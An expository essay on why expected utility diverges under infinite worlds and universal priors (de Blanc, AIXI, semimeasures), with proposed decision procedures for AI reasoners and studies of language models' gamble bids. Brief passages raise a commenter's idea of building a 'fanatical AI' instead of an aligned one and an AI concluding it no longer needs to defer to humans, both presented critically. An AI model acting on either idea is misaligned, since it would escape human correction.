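Ignoring infinite worlds causes what Bostrom calls distortion. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the universe is infinite. One project will save 1,000 people if it is infinite, and another will save one person if it is finite. Counting only the finite possibility favours the second project, even though its expected saving is 0.01 lives and the first project's is 990. Carlsmith also reports Bostrom's point that this policy would mean refusing to fund research based on infinite cosmologies, and insisting that the universe is finite even as contrary evidence accumulated. Tarsney and Wilkinson's method avoids this because it ignores the parts of the universe that we can't affect, but doesn't assume that they don't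 exist.

### Prospects over infinite worlds

A ranking of worlds isn't enough when we are unsure which world an act will produce. Hyperreal totals seem well suited to such cases, since we can multiply them by probabilities and add the results. They also give a value to the St Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ units with probability 1/2ⁿ. If we weight the prizes by their probabilities and add them in order of size, prizes of up to N units contribute log₂ N, rounded down. Ord therefore values the game at log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. A half chance of playing is worth half as much, as it should be.

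The value depends on the order of addition. As Ord notes, adding the contributions toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω instead. Valuing the game this way also conflicts with dominance. An immortal might have one unit of happiness in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none in other years. The running total after n years is log₂ n, rounded down, so this life has exactly the same hyperreal value as the game. But the game always pays a finite prize, while the life contains infinite happiness, so the life is certain to turn out better. This is why Russell and Isaacs argued that no outcome could be exactly as good as the game.

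Arntzenius avoids assigning a number to each world. His rule calculates the expected value at each place and then compares the results as if they were two worlds. Carlsmith gives an example in which each of two prospects offers an even chance of two sequences:

| | First possibility | Second possibility | Expected value at each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, … |
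| Prospect 2 | −1, 0, −1, 0, … | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 0, 2, 4, 8, … |

The running totals are 1, 2.5, 4.5, 7, … for the first prospect and 0, 2, 6, 14, … for the second. The second prospect is better because its total is higher from the third term onward.

This rule can also conflict with dominance. In Hong and Russell's infinite hotel, every guest has the same chance of a cake in both games, but the first game always produces more cakes. If each guest stays in a fixed place, the expected value at every place is the same, so Arntzenius's rule ranks the games equally. Someone who followed the rule could therefore refuse to pay anything for a change that is certain to feed more people.

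The rule also needs a way to match places across every possible world. Carlsmith imagines two kinds of space-time, A and B, that can't be matched in any natural way. One prospect gives a 99 per cent chance of an A-world where everyone has welfare 2 and a 1 per cent chance of a B-world where everyone has welfare −1. The other has the same probabilities but swaps the two welfare levels. The first seems clearly better, but we can't calculate an expected value at each place, because no place in an A-world corresponds to one in a B-world. Reducing the chance of a B-world to one in a trillion wouldn't help, since the rule can't rank the prospects if that chance is above zero.

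## Why expected utility diverges for agents with a universal prior

Extreme worlds would be less of a problem for expected utility if a good prior made them improbable enough. The best-known precise rule for penalizing complicated hypotheses, which comes from theoretical work on artificial intelligence, bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of a computer program that encodes it. Peter de Blanc proved that this penalty is too weak to make expected utility converge when utility is unbounded.

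### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting sequences. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what is generating the sequence. Its prior, called the universal prior, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, as UDASSA does for observers.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a billion zeros has low complexity, while the results of a billion coin tosses almost always need a program of about a billion bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that if a deterministic program generates a binary sequence, the number of wrong predictions made using a universal prior is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity.

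Marcus Hutter added actions to this scheme in 2000 and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It gives each environment ν that a program could generate a weight of 2^(−K(ν)) and follows the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. No computer can run AIXI, because its prior is uncomputable, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit on a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones.

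AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, and discounting bounds their total, so standard AIXI always has a finite expected utility. Expected utility can diverge when an agent has AIXI's beliefs but an unbounded utility function.

### How a short program can produce a huge utility

The universal prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time or the size of its output. *Pascal's Mugging*, the post that introduced the puzzle, uses Donald Knuth's arrow notation to illustrate how large a short program's output can be. The number 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 3³, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below.

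Even a tower of four threes is about 2 to the power 12 trillion. If a hypothesis implies that many happy lives and takes a trillion bits to describe, its weight is 2 to the power minus one trillion, so it still adds about 2 to the power 11 trillion lives to the expected total.

One enormous term doesn't make a sum diverge, though, so de Blanc's proof constructs infinitely many large ones.

### De Blanc's theorem

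De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as an unknown function f. The agent chooses a whole number as its input, and the environment returns another whole number. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its expected utility is

Σ p(f) × U(f(k)),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses, p(f) is the probability of f, and U is the utility of the output. The theorem has three conditions:

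- Every computable function that fits the data has a positive probability.
- An algorithm can take any program and calculate a positive number that is no greater than the probability of the function it computes, provided the program halts on every input.
- The absolute value of U never falls below some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions the sum doesn't converge for any untried input. Every unbounded computable utility function meets the last condition, because its own absolute value can serve as the lower bound. Bounded utility functions always have convergent expectations, so a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

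The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink:

1. Number all programs. Let B(j) be the largest output that any program numbered up to j gives on input k, ignoring programs that never halt.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, after adding a constant if necessary, some computable function F would always be greater than B. A program can make use of its own number, so there is a program, numbered p, that calculates F(p) and outputs it. Then B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
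3. Turn each program n into a hypothesis G(n) about the environment. For inputs the agent has tried, G(n) returns the known results. For any other input, it runs program n on k, gets a number N, and searches for an output whose utility is at least N in absolute value.
4. An algorithm can construct G(n) from n and calculate a lower bound on its probability. There is therefore a computable function q such that, for every n up to j, the hypothesis G(n) has a probability of at least 1/q(j) if program n halts on k.
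5. By step 2, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many values of j. For each of them, take the program that outputs B(j) and the hypothesis built from it. The hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j) and a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value, so the product is at least 1 in absolute value.

The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it can't converge in any order. Replacing q with 1,000q in step 5 gives infinitely many terms of size 1,000 or more.

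A commenter on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a 2011 discussion of the proof, thinks the result is easy to oversell because the algorithm has to put a lower bound on a program's probability before knowing whether the program halts and so counts as a hypothesis. The proof depends on this condition, but it is natural for a universal prior, since measuring a program's length doesn't require running it.

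### Agents that keep acting and learning

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that acts and perceives forever, with a utility function over the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. Suppose an algorithm can compute, from the beginning of a sequence, a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and that these minimums have no upper limit. Then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

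Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem. The proof uses environments that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far and then deliver a sequence of enormous utility. These environments fit the data perfectly, so updating never lowers their probability.

The prior includes environments that deliver enormous utility only if the agent's next action is A, and others that deliver it only if the action is B. The difference in expected utility between a policy that chooses A and one that chooses B therefore contains infinitely many large terms of each sign. These terms remain even if the contributions from environments that ignore the agent's actions cancel, since those environments add the same amount to every policy.

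Someone in the 2011 discussion suggested that the 2009 result might be an argument for discounting the future. Discounting isn't enough by itself, because an environment could provide an enormous reward at the next step. Discounting works for AIXI only because each reward is also bounded.

### Testing the ways out

De Blanc lists four possible changes: bounding utility, making it uncomputable, making it depend on more than perceptions, and considering fewer hypotheses.

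Bounding utility always makes expected utility converge, with the drawbacks described earlier, but under a universal prior an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on where the bound lies. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) exploit this deliberately in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. Suppose the agent expects 0.9 per step from familiar behaviour and considers a new plan that will yield either 1 per step or −L per step. It will accept the plan only if the chance of −L is below 0.1/(L + 1), which is one in ten if L is 0 and one in 10,000 if L is 999. If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. The design is promising for safety, but a reward the agent never receives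 can determine what it does.

The choice of programming language also matters more for action than for prediction. Bounding utility guarantees that expected utility exists, but a bad choice of language can still make maximizing it unwise. *Bad Universal Priors* constructs a prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, provided the policy's expected rewards don't get too close to zero. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, this "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to environments that punish any deviation from the policy with zero reward forever. Because AIXI never deviates, it never discovers that this belief is wrong.

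De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions. This function is unbounded, yet de Blanc says that every policy has a finite expected utility. That is correct for the paper's illustrative prior, which gives program number i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. But this prior falls far faster than a universal prior. Program number one million is only about 20 bits long, so a universal prior gives it a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ under the paper's prior.

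The example fails with the universal prior itself. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that the sum of K(s) × 2^(−K(s)) over all finite strings s is infinite:

1. Suppose the sum had a finite value d. Dividing each term by d would give weights with a total of one, and an algorithm could approximate these weights from below.
2. A universal prior is at least as large as any such set of weights, apart from a constant factor. So for some constant c, K(s) × 2^(−K(s))/d is at most c × 2^(−K(s)) for every string.
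3. K(s) would then be at most cd for every string, but complexity has no upper limit.

An environment can print any string s, mark its end and then send blank percepts forever, so the expected complexity of the agent's perceptions is infinite too. Tadaki's proof also covers functions that grow much more slowly, such as the logarithm of the complexity rounded down. An uncomputable utility function could still have a finite expectation, but only if it grew more slowly than any of these computable functions of complexity, and it is hard to see why anyone would have such values.

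De Blanc admits that making utility depend only on perceptions is questionable, since people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. Alex Mennen's 2012 post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* therefore defines utility over the program that generates the world, together with the agent's actions. This removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its own input. The 2009 theorem doesn't cover such an agent, but Mennen still has to assume that utility is bounded, because the expected utility sum might not converge otherwise.

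The remaining option is to consider fewer hypotheses. The failed counterexample in the 2011 discussion does this by allowing only one hypothesis for each positive whole number i, with probability 3/4ⁱ and utility below 2ⁱ, so the expected utility is less than 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a positive probability for every computable function that fits the data. Restricting the hypotheses this way would mean giving zero probability to many that no evidence has ruled out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics will fail on one particular day.

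A prior could instead keep every computable hypothesis but penalize running time as well as length, for example by dividing a program's weight by the number of steps it takes to finish. A program of ℓ bits that simulates n happy lives needs at least n steps, so it adds at most n × 2⁻ˡ/n = 2⁻ˡ to the expected number of lives, and all such programs together add at most one. This prior violates de Blanc's condition on lower bounds, because no algorithm can work out in advance how long every program will run.

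Penalizing hypotheses for the computation time they require can avoid the divergence, but it also counts a universe's size against a theory, as Olum's penalty on large universes does. A universe full of real galaxies takes far more computation than one in which only their light exists, so the penalty favours the second even if both have equally short programs. The penalty also doesn't help an agent whose utility depends on a number that someone merely describes, since writing "3↑↑↑3" takes very little time.

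### Utility that grows with population

An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, constructs the divergence directly for a totalist, without assuming that utility depends on perceptions. For each whole number m, it imagines a program that does the following:

1. It reproduces all your observations so far from a stored copy.
2. It calculates m↑↑↑m.
3. It simulates that many long, happy lives.

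The stored observations and the instructions take some number of bits, C, which may be huge but doesn't depend on m. Specifying m takes about log₂ m more. The program's weight is therefore about 2^(−C)/m, and it contributes about

2^(−C) × (m↑↑↑m)/m

to the expected number of happy lives. Apart from the factor of 2^(−C), the contribution is 1 for m = 1 and 2 for m = 2. For m = 3 it is a third of a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. The terms grow without limit, so the expected number of happy lives is infinite whatever the value of C.

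Other programs simulate equally many miserable lives, so the expected number of happy lives minus miserable ones is undefined. Ord's hyperreal numbers could assign a value to an infinite expected number of happy lives, but that value would depend on the order in which we add the terms, as it does in the St Petersburg game.

Relative expectation theory doesn't solve the problem for totalists either, because a universal prior includes programs that create m↑↑↑m lives only if you donate to charity, and others that create them only if you don't. The expected difference between donating and not donating is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

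A similar program could create m↑↑↑m observers who all share your evidence. Every such world is finite, but the expected number of these observers is infinite, so SIA has no posterior under a universal prior. Heavy-tailed priors need not be contrived, since the universal prior is one of the best-known formal versions of Occam's razor and has a far heavier tail than the 1/n² example.

SSA would reduce the probability of worlds with vast numbers of observers unlike you, much as a leverage penalty does. According to the draft, this helps only if every being that matters morally also counts as an observer. Otherwise a program could create m↑↑↑m beings whose welfare matters but who don't affect SSA's calculation.

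A real machine can consider only finitely many programs, so its expected utilities are finite. But for any limit on program length, some longer program contributes more to expected utility than all the programs below the limit combined. Raising the limit can therefore reverse the machine's choice.

### Missing probability as death or ignorance

The probabilities that AIXI's prior assigns to the possible next percepts can also sum to less than 1. This is because the prior includes programs that produce a few percepts and then halt or run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so the prior can't exclude them all. Probabilities with this kind of gap form a semimeasure. If they sum to 0.8 after a given history, the missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss.

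In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the loss as the agent's probability of dying and prove that the agent acts as if death led to zero reward forever. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would not normally affect an agent's choices, but here it can. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are positive but seeks it if they are all negative. AIXI also becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, whatever the true risk, because its history contains only steps it has survived.

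Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories. If missing probability means death, someone has to assign a utility to every history that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent ignorance: a program has failed to make a prediction, so the missing 0.2 could belong to any continuation. They then use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function u is

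∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability, under the semimeasure ν, that utility is at least b. If u is bounded, this is the lowest expected utility that any way of distributing the missing probability could give.

Suppose one percept leads to a utility of 10 with probability 0.5, another leads to a utility of 4 with probability 0.3, and the remaining probability of 0.2 is missing. Every continuation has a utility of at least 4, so the integral is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7. The table compares this result with two other treatments, before and after subtracting 10 from both utilities.

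| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility | After subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, always worth zero | 6.2 | −1.8 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | 7 | −3 |
| Rescaling the other probabilities to sum to one | 7.75 | −2.25 |

The Choquet integral and the rescaled expectation both fall by 10, as they should. If we treat the gap as death, the expected utility falls by only 8, because the utility of death stays at zero.

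Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the usual value of a policy when rewards are non-negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever. An algorithm can also approximate the integral from below whenever the utilities and the semimeasure can be approximated from below, which isn't always true of expected utility under the death interpretation.

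The case for ignorance is stronger than the case for pessimism. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of the research, argues that programs are likely to stop after histories that are simple to describe, many of which have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. It finds no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst, and some support for rescaling. Wyeth and Hutter also say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

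Their utility functions are more general than AIXI's rewards, but they are still bounded. Wyeth and Hutter allow only finitely many actions and percepts at each step, and they require utility to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of an infinite history determines its utility as closely as desired. These assumptions rule out unbounded utility:

1. Suppose utility has no upper limit. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so at least one of them must have continuations of unlimited utility.
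2. The same is true of the second step, the third and so on. Choosing such a step each time produces an infinite history in which every beginning has continuations of unlimited utility.
3. That history has some finite utility. By continuity, all continuations of a long enough beginning have utilities within one unit of it, which contradicts step 2.

Continuity therefore excludes an agent that wants to postpone a disaster for as many days as possible, because no finite utility for the history without a disaster would make the agent's utility function continuous.

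Without continuity, de Blanc's problem would return, and the Choquet integral wouldn't solve it. The integral applies a pessimistic value only to missing probability, and the environments in de Blanc's proof predict every percept, so they have no missing probability. For a non-negative utility function that meets de Blanc's conditions, those environments alone make the integral infinite. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the integral can become infinity minus infinity.

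## How an AI reasoner can decide when the sums diverge

A real AI system considers only finitely many hypotheses, so it always gets a finite answer, but that answer may depend more on where the system stopped adding hypotheses than on the options it was comparing.

The sums can diverge even for ordinary questions. Christiano says that practical problems turned him against unbounded utilities more than impossibility proofs did. He had tried to estimate how valuable it is to speed up technological progress and how bad it would be if a misaligned AI took over the world, but he could not get coherent answers using utilities proportional to population.

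The results so far suggest a procedure for such cases. It is an inference from them, not an established method:

1. Check that the posterior and the expected values exist.
2. Compare the differences between the options before comparing totals.
3. Vary the cutoff and the tail of the prior.
4. See whether several repairs to expected utility theory favour the same option.
5. If they don't, report that the calculation gives no verdict, and don't let it override well-supported finite reasons.

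### Reasons for the steps

The first step is to check algebraically whether the expectation diverges, because a simulation can hide the divergence. If a system averages a million population sizes drawn from the 1/n² prior, it will usually get about 10. With a billion draws, the average usually rises only to about 14. This looks like convergence, but the expectation is infinite.

A safer test is to check how fast the terms shrink. As in the earlier example, if the prior falls as 1/nˢ and the stakes grow in proportion to n, SIA gives a finite expectation only if s is greater than 3. De Blanc's theorem already shows that the sum doesn't converge for a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function.

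If the reasoner starts by comparing the differences between options, infinite quantities that are the same under every option cancel out. A commenter on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* likewise proposes a procedure that begins by ignoring whatever the choice doesn't affect. Comparing differences doesn't help if the difference itself diverges.

A system should assume that the far-fetched benefits and the far-fetched harms cancel only if it can point to a symmetry between them, because infinity minus infinity can have any value or none. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* discusses whether they cancel in the case of working towards or against creating universes in laboratories, and says that if they do, this certainly isn't obvious.

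An AI reasoner can vary the cutoff because a divergent sum may give no answer until the reasoner chooses one. If every plausible cutoff favours the same option, choosing among them doesn't change the decision. The prior's tail needs a separate test, because a result that hardly depends on the cutoff under one prior may depend on it completely under another.

A small probability alone doesn't make an expected value diverge. Tarsney (2026) notes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years. At that rate, the chance of an impact in the next century is about one in 1.5 million. If an impact killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be about 5,000 deaths. That figure doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a planner can use it to compare asteroid defence with other uses of the same money.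 The problem returns only if the planner also counts future generations and nobody knows how many there could be.

In the fourth step, the reasoner looks for agreement between theories instead of averaging them. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a post from December 2025, compares three views of risk: fanaticism, ignoring very small risks, and bounded utility. It argues that the fanatical view wins if we are unsure which is right. This is a danger for anyone who combines the theories as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Checking for agreement avoids that danger, but it gives no guidance when the theories disagree, and someone still has to choose which theories to check.

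Christiano gives a reason to rely on ordinary evidence in the last step. Suppose a pivotal decision could affect an enormous number of people. A universe with that many people would plausibly also contain an enormous number who wrongly believe they are making that decision. If they all made sacrifices based on that belief, their combined losses could be as large as the benefit at stake. So it makes sense to act on the belief only if you have ordinary evidence that your decision is pivotal. The argument assumes that the number of mistaken people grows with the stakes, which Christiano calls plausible but not obvious.

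An agent that can't rank its options can also lose by trading carelessly, like the person who swapped incomparable worlds and ended up a dollar poorer. Tarsney argues that such an agent can stay rational if it rules out sequences of choices that lead to a dominated result. Once it has given up an option, it must not later accept a worse version of it. An AI system would therefore need to keep a record of the options it has given up, and to share that record across sessions and copies that act for the same person.

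The fifth step's weakness is its resemblance to tail discounting. A system that ignores a calculation because the result depends on improbable extremes may sometimes ignore an extreme that matters. The step is easier to defend as a rule for acting under confusion than as a theory of what is best.

### A cutoff that matters and one that doesn't

In an invented example, option A saves 1,000 lives for certain, and option B gives each of n future people a benefit worth 1 per cent of a life. B does more good if n is above 100,000, but nobody knows n.

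Consider two proper priors for n. The first is the 1/n² prior, under which the chance that n exceeds 100,000 is about six in a million. The second is proportional to 1/n¹·⁵, which makes that chance about one in 400. The expected value of B is infinite under both. If we exclude every n above a cutoff N, the expected number of lives' worth of benefit is about

0.0061 × (ln N + 0.58)

under the first prior and about 0.0077 × √N under the second.

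| Largest n allowed | Value of B in lives, 1/n² prior | Value of B in lives, 1/n¹·⁵ prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.14 | 770 |
| 10¹² | 0.17 | 7,700 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.34 | 7.7 billion |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.4 | 7.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 140 | 7.7 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷ |

Under the 1/n² prior, B overtakes A only if the cutoff is above about 10⁷¹⁴⁰⁰. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives is far below that, so in practice the choice of cutoff doesn't change the verdict for A. Under the other prior, B overtakes A at a cutoff of about 17 billion. Two sensible people could set the cutoff at 10 billion and 20 billion beneficiaries, and the first would choose A while the second would choose B.

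Every number in the table is already finite, so it wouldn't help to insist, as a commenter on *On infinite ethics* does, that value is finite for the purpose of making decisions.

The first verdict is robust only for someone who is confident about the tail of the prior. If the prior falls as 1/n¹·⁹⁹ instead of 1/n², the crossover drops from 10⁷¹⁴⁰⁰ to about 10³²², and if it falls as 1/n¹·⁹, the crossover is about 10⁴². Mixing priors also lowers the crossover. Someone who gives the 1/n¹·⁵ prior a credence of one in a million, and the 1/n² prior the rest, should switch to B at a cutoff of about 1.7 × 10²². A system that varied only the cutoff would not detect this sensitivity to the prior.

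The next table applies some of the repairs without a cutoff. For bounded utility, it applies the earlier function n/(n + K) to the n future people plus the lives or benefits the option adds.

| Repair | 1/n² prior | 1/n¹·⁵ prior |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | A, unless K is above about 10⁷¹'⁴⁰⁰ | A if K is below about 28 billion, otherwise B |
| Tail discounting | A, unless the threshold is below about one in 10⁷¹'⁴⁰⁰ | A if the threshold is above about one in 170,000, otherwise B |
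| Stochastic dominance, without background uncertainty | Either | Either |
| Relative expectations | B | B |
| Goodsell's theory | B | B |

Relative expectations and Goodsell's theory favour B even under the 1/n² prior, but only because they include populations too large to write out in 71,000 digits. Someone who rules out such populations can choose A with confidence. Otherwise the repairs disagree, and by the fifth step the 1,000 certain lives are the better-supported reason.

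Under the 1/n¹·⁵ prior, an honest system should report that the calculation doesn't settle the question, and say what would. For example, good evidence that at least 200,000 people will benefit would be an ordinary finite reason to choose B. Learning more about n is therefore likely to be more useful than refining the expected value.

### Following the mathematics

Some philosophers would rather accept strange results than set a calculation aside. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research into computers made of positronium, an exotic kind of atom. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many future lives possible, so expected value theory favours it. Wilkinson argues that refusing all such gambles has serious drawbacks, including judgements that depend on distant events nobody can affect.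 *Why I'm a fanatic* takes a similar position, and treats the trouble with divergent series as a strange feature of the mathematics, not a flaw in fanaticism.

This is consistent, and rejecting it has real drawbacks. But anyone who follows the mathematics needs it to give a definite answer. In the example, the answer is B under both priors. In the Pasadena game, the sum depends on the order in which the terms are added, so a fanatic also needs something like Goodsell's symmetry principles.

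Even when every expectation is finite, the results can be hard to accept. *Tiny probabilities of great value* retells the story of a person who makes 50,000 trades with the devil, and points out that the person could have stopped with a chance above 99 per cent of ten billion happy years.

### Bounding the utility function

Bounded utility guarantees an answer, and Christiano finds a bound plausible in its own right. He imagines two equally simple universes, one with 10²⁰ people and one with 10³⁰. He says he might care twice as much about what happens in the larger one, but not ten billion times as much. He accepts that this means caring less about each person if the universe is large.

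The answer still depends on the bound. In the example, raising K from 20 billion to 40 billion reverses the choice under the 1/n¹·⁵ prior, and decision theory doesn't determine K. If an AI system acts for someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, imposing a bound would also change that person's values, which would be a reason to tell them about the choice of bound.

A bound on utility doesn't reliably keep a reasoner from favoring long shots either. Tarsney describes someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and have an excellent future. Most outcomes this person expects are already close to the upper limit, so saving one more life adds almost no utility. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can then be worth more, because it moves probability from a much worse outcome to one near the limit.

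### Leaving the question to successors

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith advises helping humanity reach a wiser and more capable future, and letting those who live then deal with infinities. He thinks a satisfactory theory is much more than a few papers away and may need concepts that people can't yet understand. He would be nervous about anyone who left a job preventing pandemics because of an argument about infinite value. But he doesn't expect wiser successors to ignore infinities, and he can imagine them being horrified at how casually people treat them now.

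Christiano similarly advises keeping options open, finding out more and staying sane when the stakes are very large but bounded. One can infer that an AI system should prefer reversible actions, collect evidence, and leave people able to correct its conclusions. This fits the fifth step well, since an option that remains available can still be chosen after someone finds a better theory.

The obvious drawback is delay. In the example, the 1,000 people may die while the system investigates n. Keeping options open is therefore a good policy when waiting does little harm, but a much worse one when it means withholding help that clearly works.

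Infinite stakes can also determine an AI's whole policy. A commenter on *Why I'm a fanatic* suggests that the best plan by expected value might be to fill the universe with computers that work out how to produce infinite value, and run them for as long as the universe can support them before trying to act. The commenter adds that we might then want to build a "fanatical AI" instead of an aligned one. This plan keeps options open in a sense, but it gives up everything else people might want from the future.

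The case for protecting the future often rests on the same assumptions. Beckstead (2013) argues that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, but finds that the simplest plausible assumptions behind this conclusion imply fanaticism about infinitely good outcomes. Christiano avoids the problem by assuming bounded utility, and says the argument for keeping options open fails if utility is unbounded or infinite.

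There are also finite reasons to protect the future, so this objection isn't decisive. Billions of people alive now would die in a global catastrophe, and better-informed people usually make better decisions. If the policy rests on these reasons, they justify spending some but not all resources on research and caution. A capable AI system might also conclude that it is the wise successor Carlsmith had in mind and no longer needs to defer. That would defeat the purpose of deferring if its confidence came from the kind of calculation that deferral was meant to restrain.

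### Infinity as a warning sign

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* introduces the idea that some theories work in ordinary contexts and break down at the extremes. The paper's comparison is with classical mechanics, which works well for everyday objects but fails at very high speeds and very small scales. Barrett defends the common-sense view that we needn't worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value, and argues that fanatics face many of the same problems as moderates. On this approach, an infinite payoff is a sign that the theory is being used outside the range in which it can be trusted.

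The comparison with classical mechanics is helpful but incomplete. Physicists know roughly where classical mechanics fails because they have a better theory and experiments to compare it with, but decision theorists have no such theory or experiments for infinite stakes.

*Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* objects more directly that the puzzle is essentially the same if we replace infinitely many laboratory universes with a sufficiently large finite number. A system that reacted only to infinities would therefore miss most of the difficult cases, including the crossover at 17 billion. It could also reject a sound theory of an infinite universe, which is the distortion Bostrom warned about. Sensitivity to arbitrary choices is a better warning sign than infinity because it flags the large finite cases but not harmless infinities.

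### How language models respond

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, and allowed them to answer only with a number. They ran each model repeatedly at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At the lower temperature, 25 models gave finite bids, with a median of $20. At the higher one, 26 did, with a median of $10.

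The models bid differently when Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses. This version pays 2²⁰ dollars if no heads appears, so its expected value is 20 + 1 = 21 dollars, and most of the models bid exactly $21. The full game always pays at least as much and can pay more, yet many models bid less for it. Although the experiment can't show what caused the bids, the models probably calculate the expected value when the sum is finite and give a conventional answer, which resembles human caution, when it isn't.

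Asking for the expected value first made little difference, as 23 of the 28 models still gave finite bids for the full game. But stating the player's total money, either $100 or $10,000, had a large effect. Huang and colleagues classed 13 models as bidding up to the mathematical limit, which usually means staking everything on one game. A system that offers $20 in one conversation and its user's entire savings in another lacks a stable way of handling a divergent sum.

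The models in the test were released by April 2026, and most ran without extended reasoning, so newer systems may do better. On ordinary gambles, recent models already follow expected value closely. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 99.2 per cent of gambles worth more than a sure alternative and 2.6 per cent of those worth less. The older GPT-4o-mini took 82.9 and 53.6 per cent. Good performance on finite gambles helps with the second and third steps of the procedure, but it doesn't show that a model would notice when an expectation doesn't exist.

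*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of self-locating beliefs in early 2026, in which seven leading models all gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, as SIA does. It calls the test an exploration and warns that asking for each model's "personal" answer may have influenced the results. Claude sometimes switched to a halfer position after reading arguments for it.

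The same post tested Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box containing $1,000. All seven models took only the closed box. With $1,001 in place of the million, two models switched to taking both. The switch may be reasonable, since the expected values change too, but it suggests that not all of the first answers came from a fixed principle.

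None of these questions requires a model to recognize that no posterior exists. The version of Sleeping Beauty in which each tails doubles the number of awakenings would test this better. A model that applies SIA correctly would report that the weights have no finite total, so repeating "one third" would be wrong.
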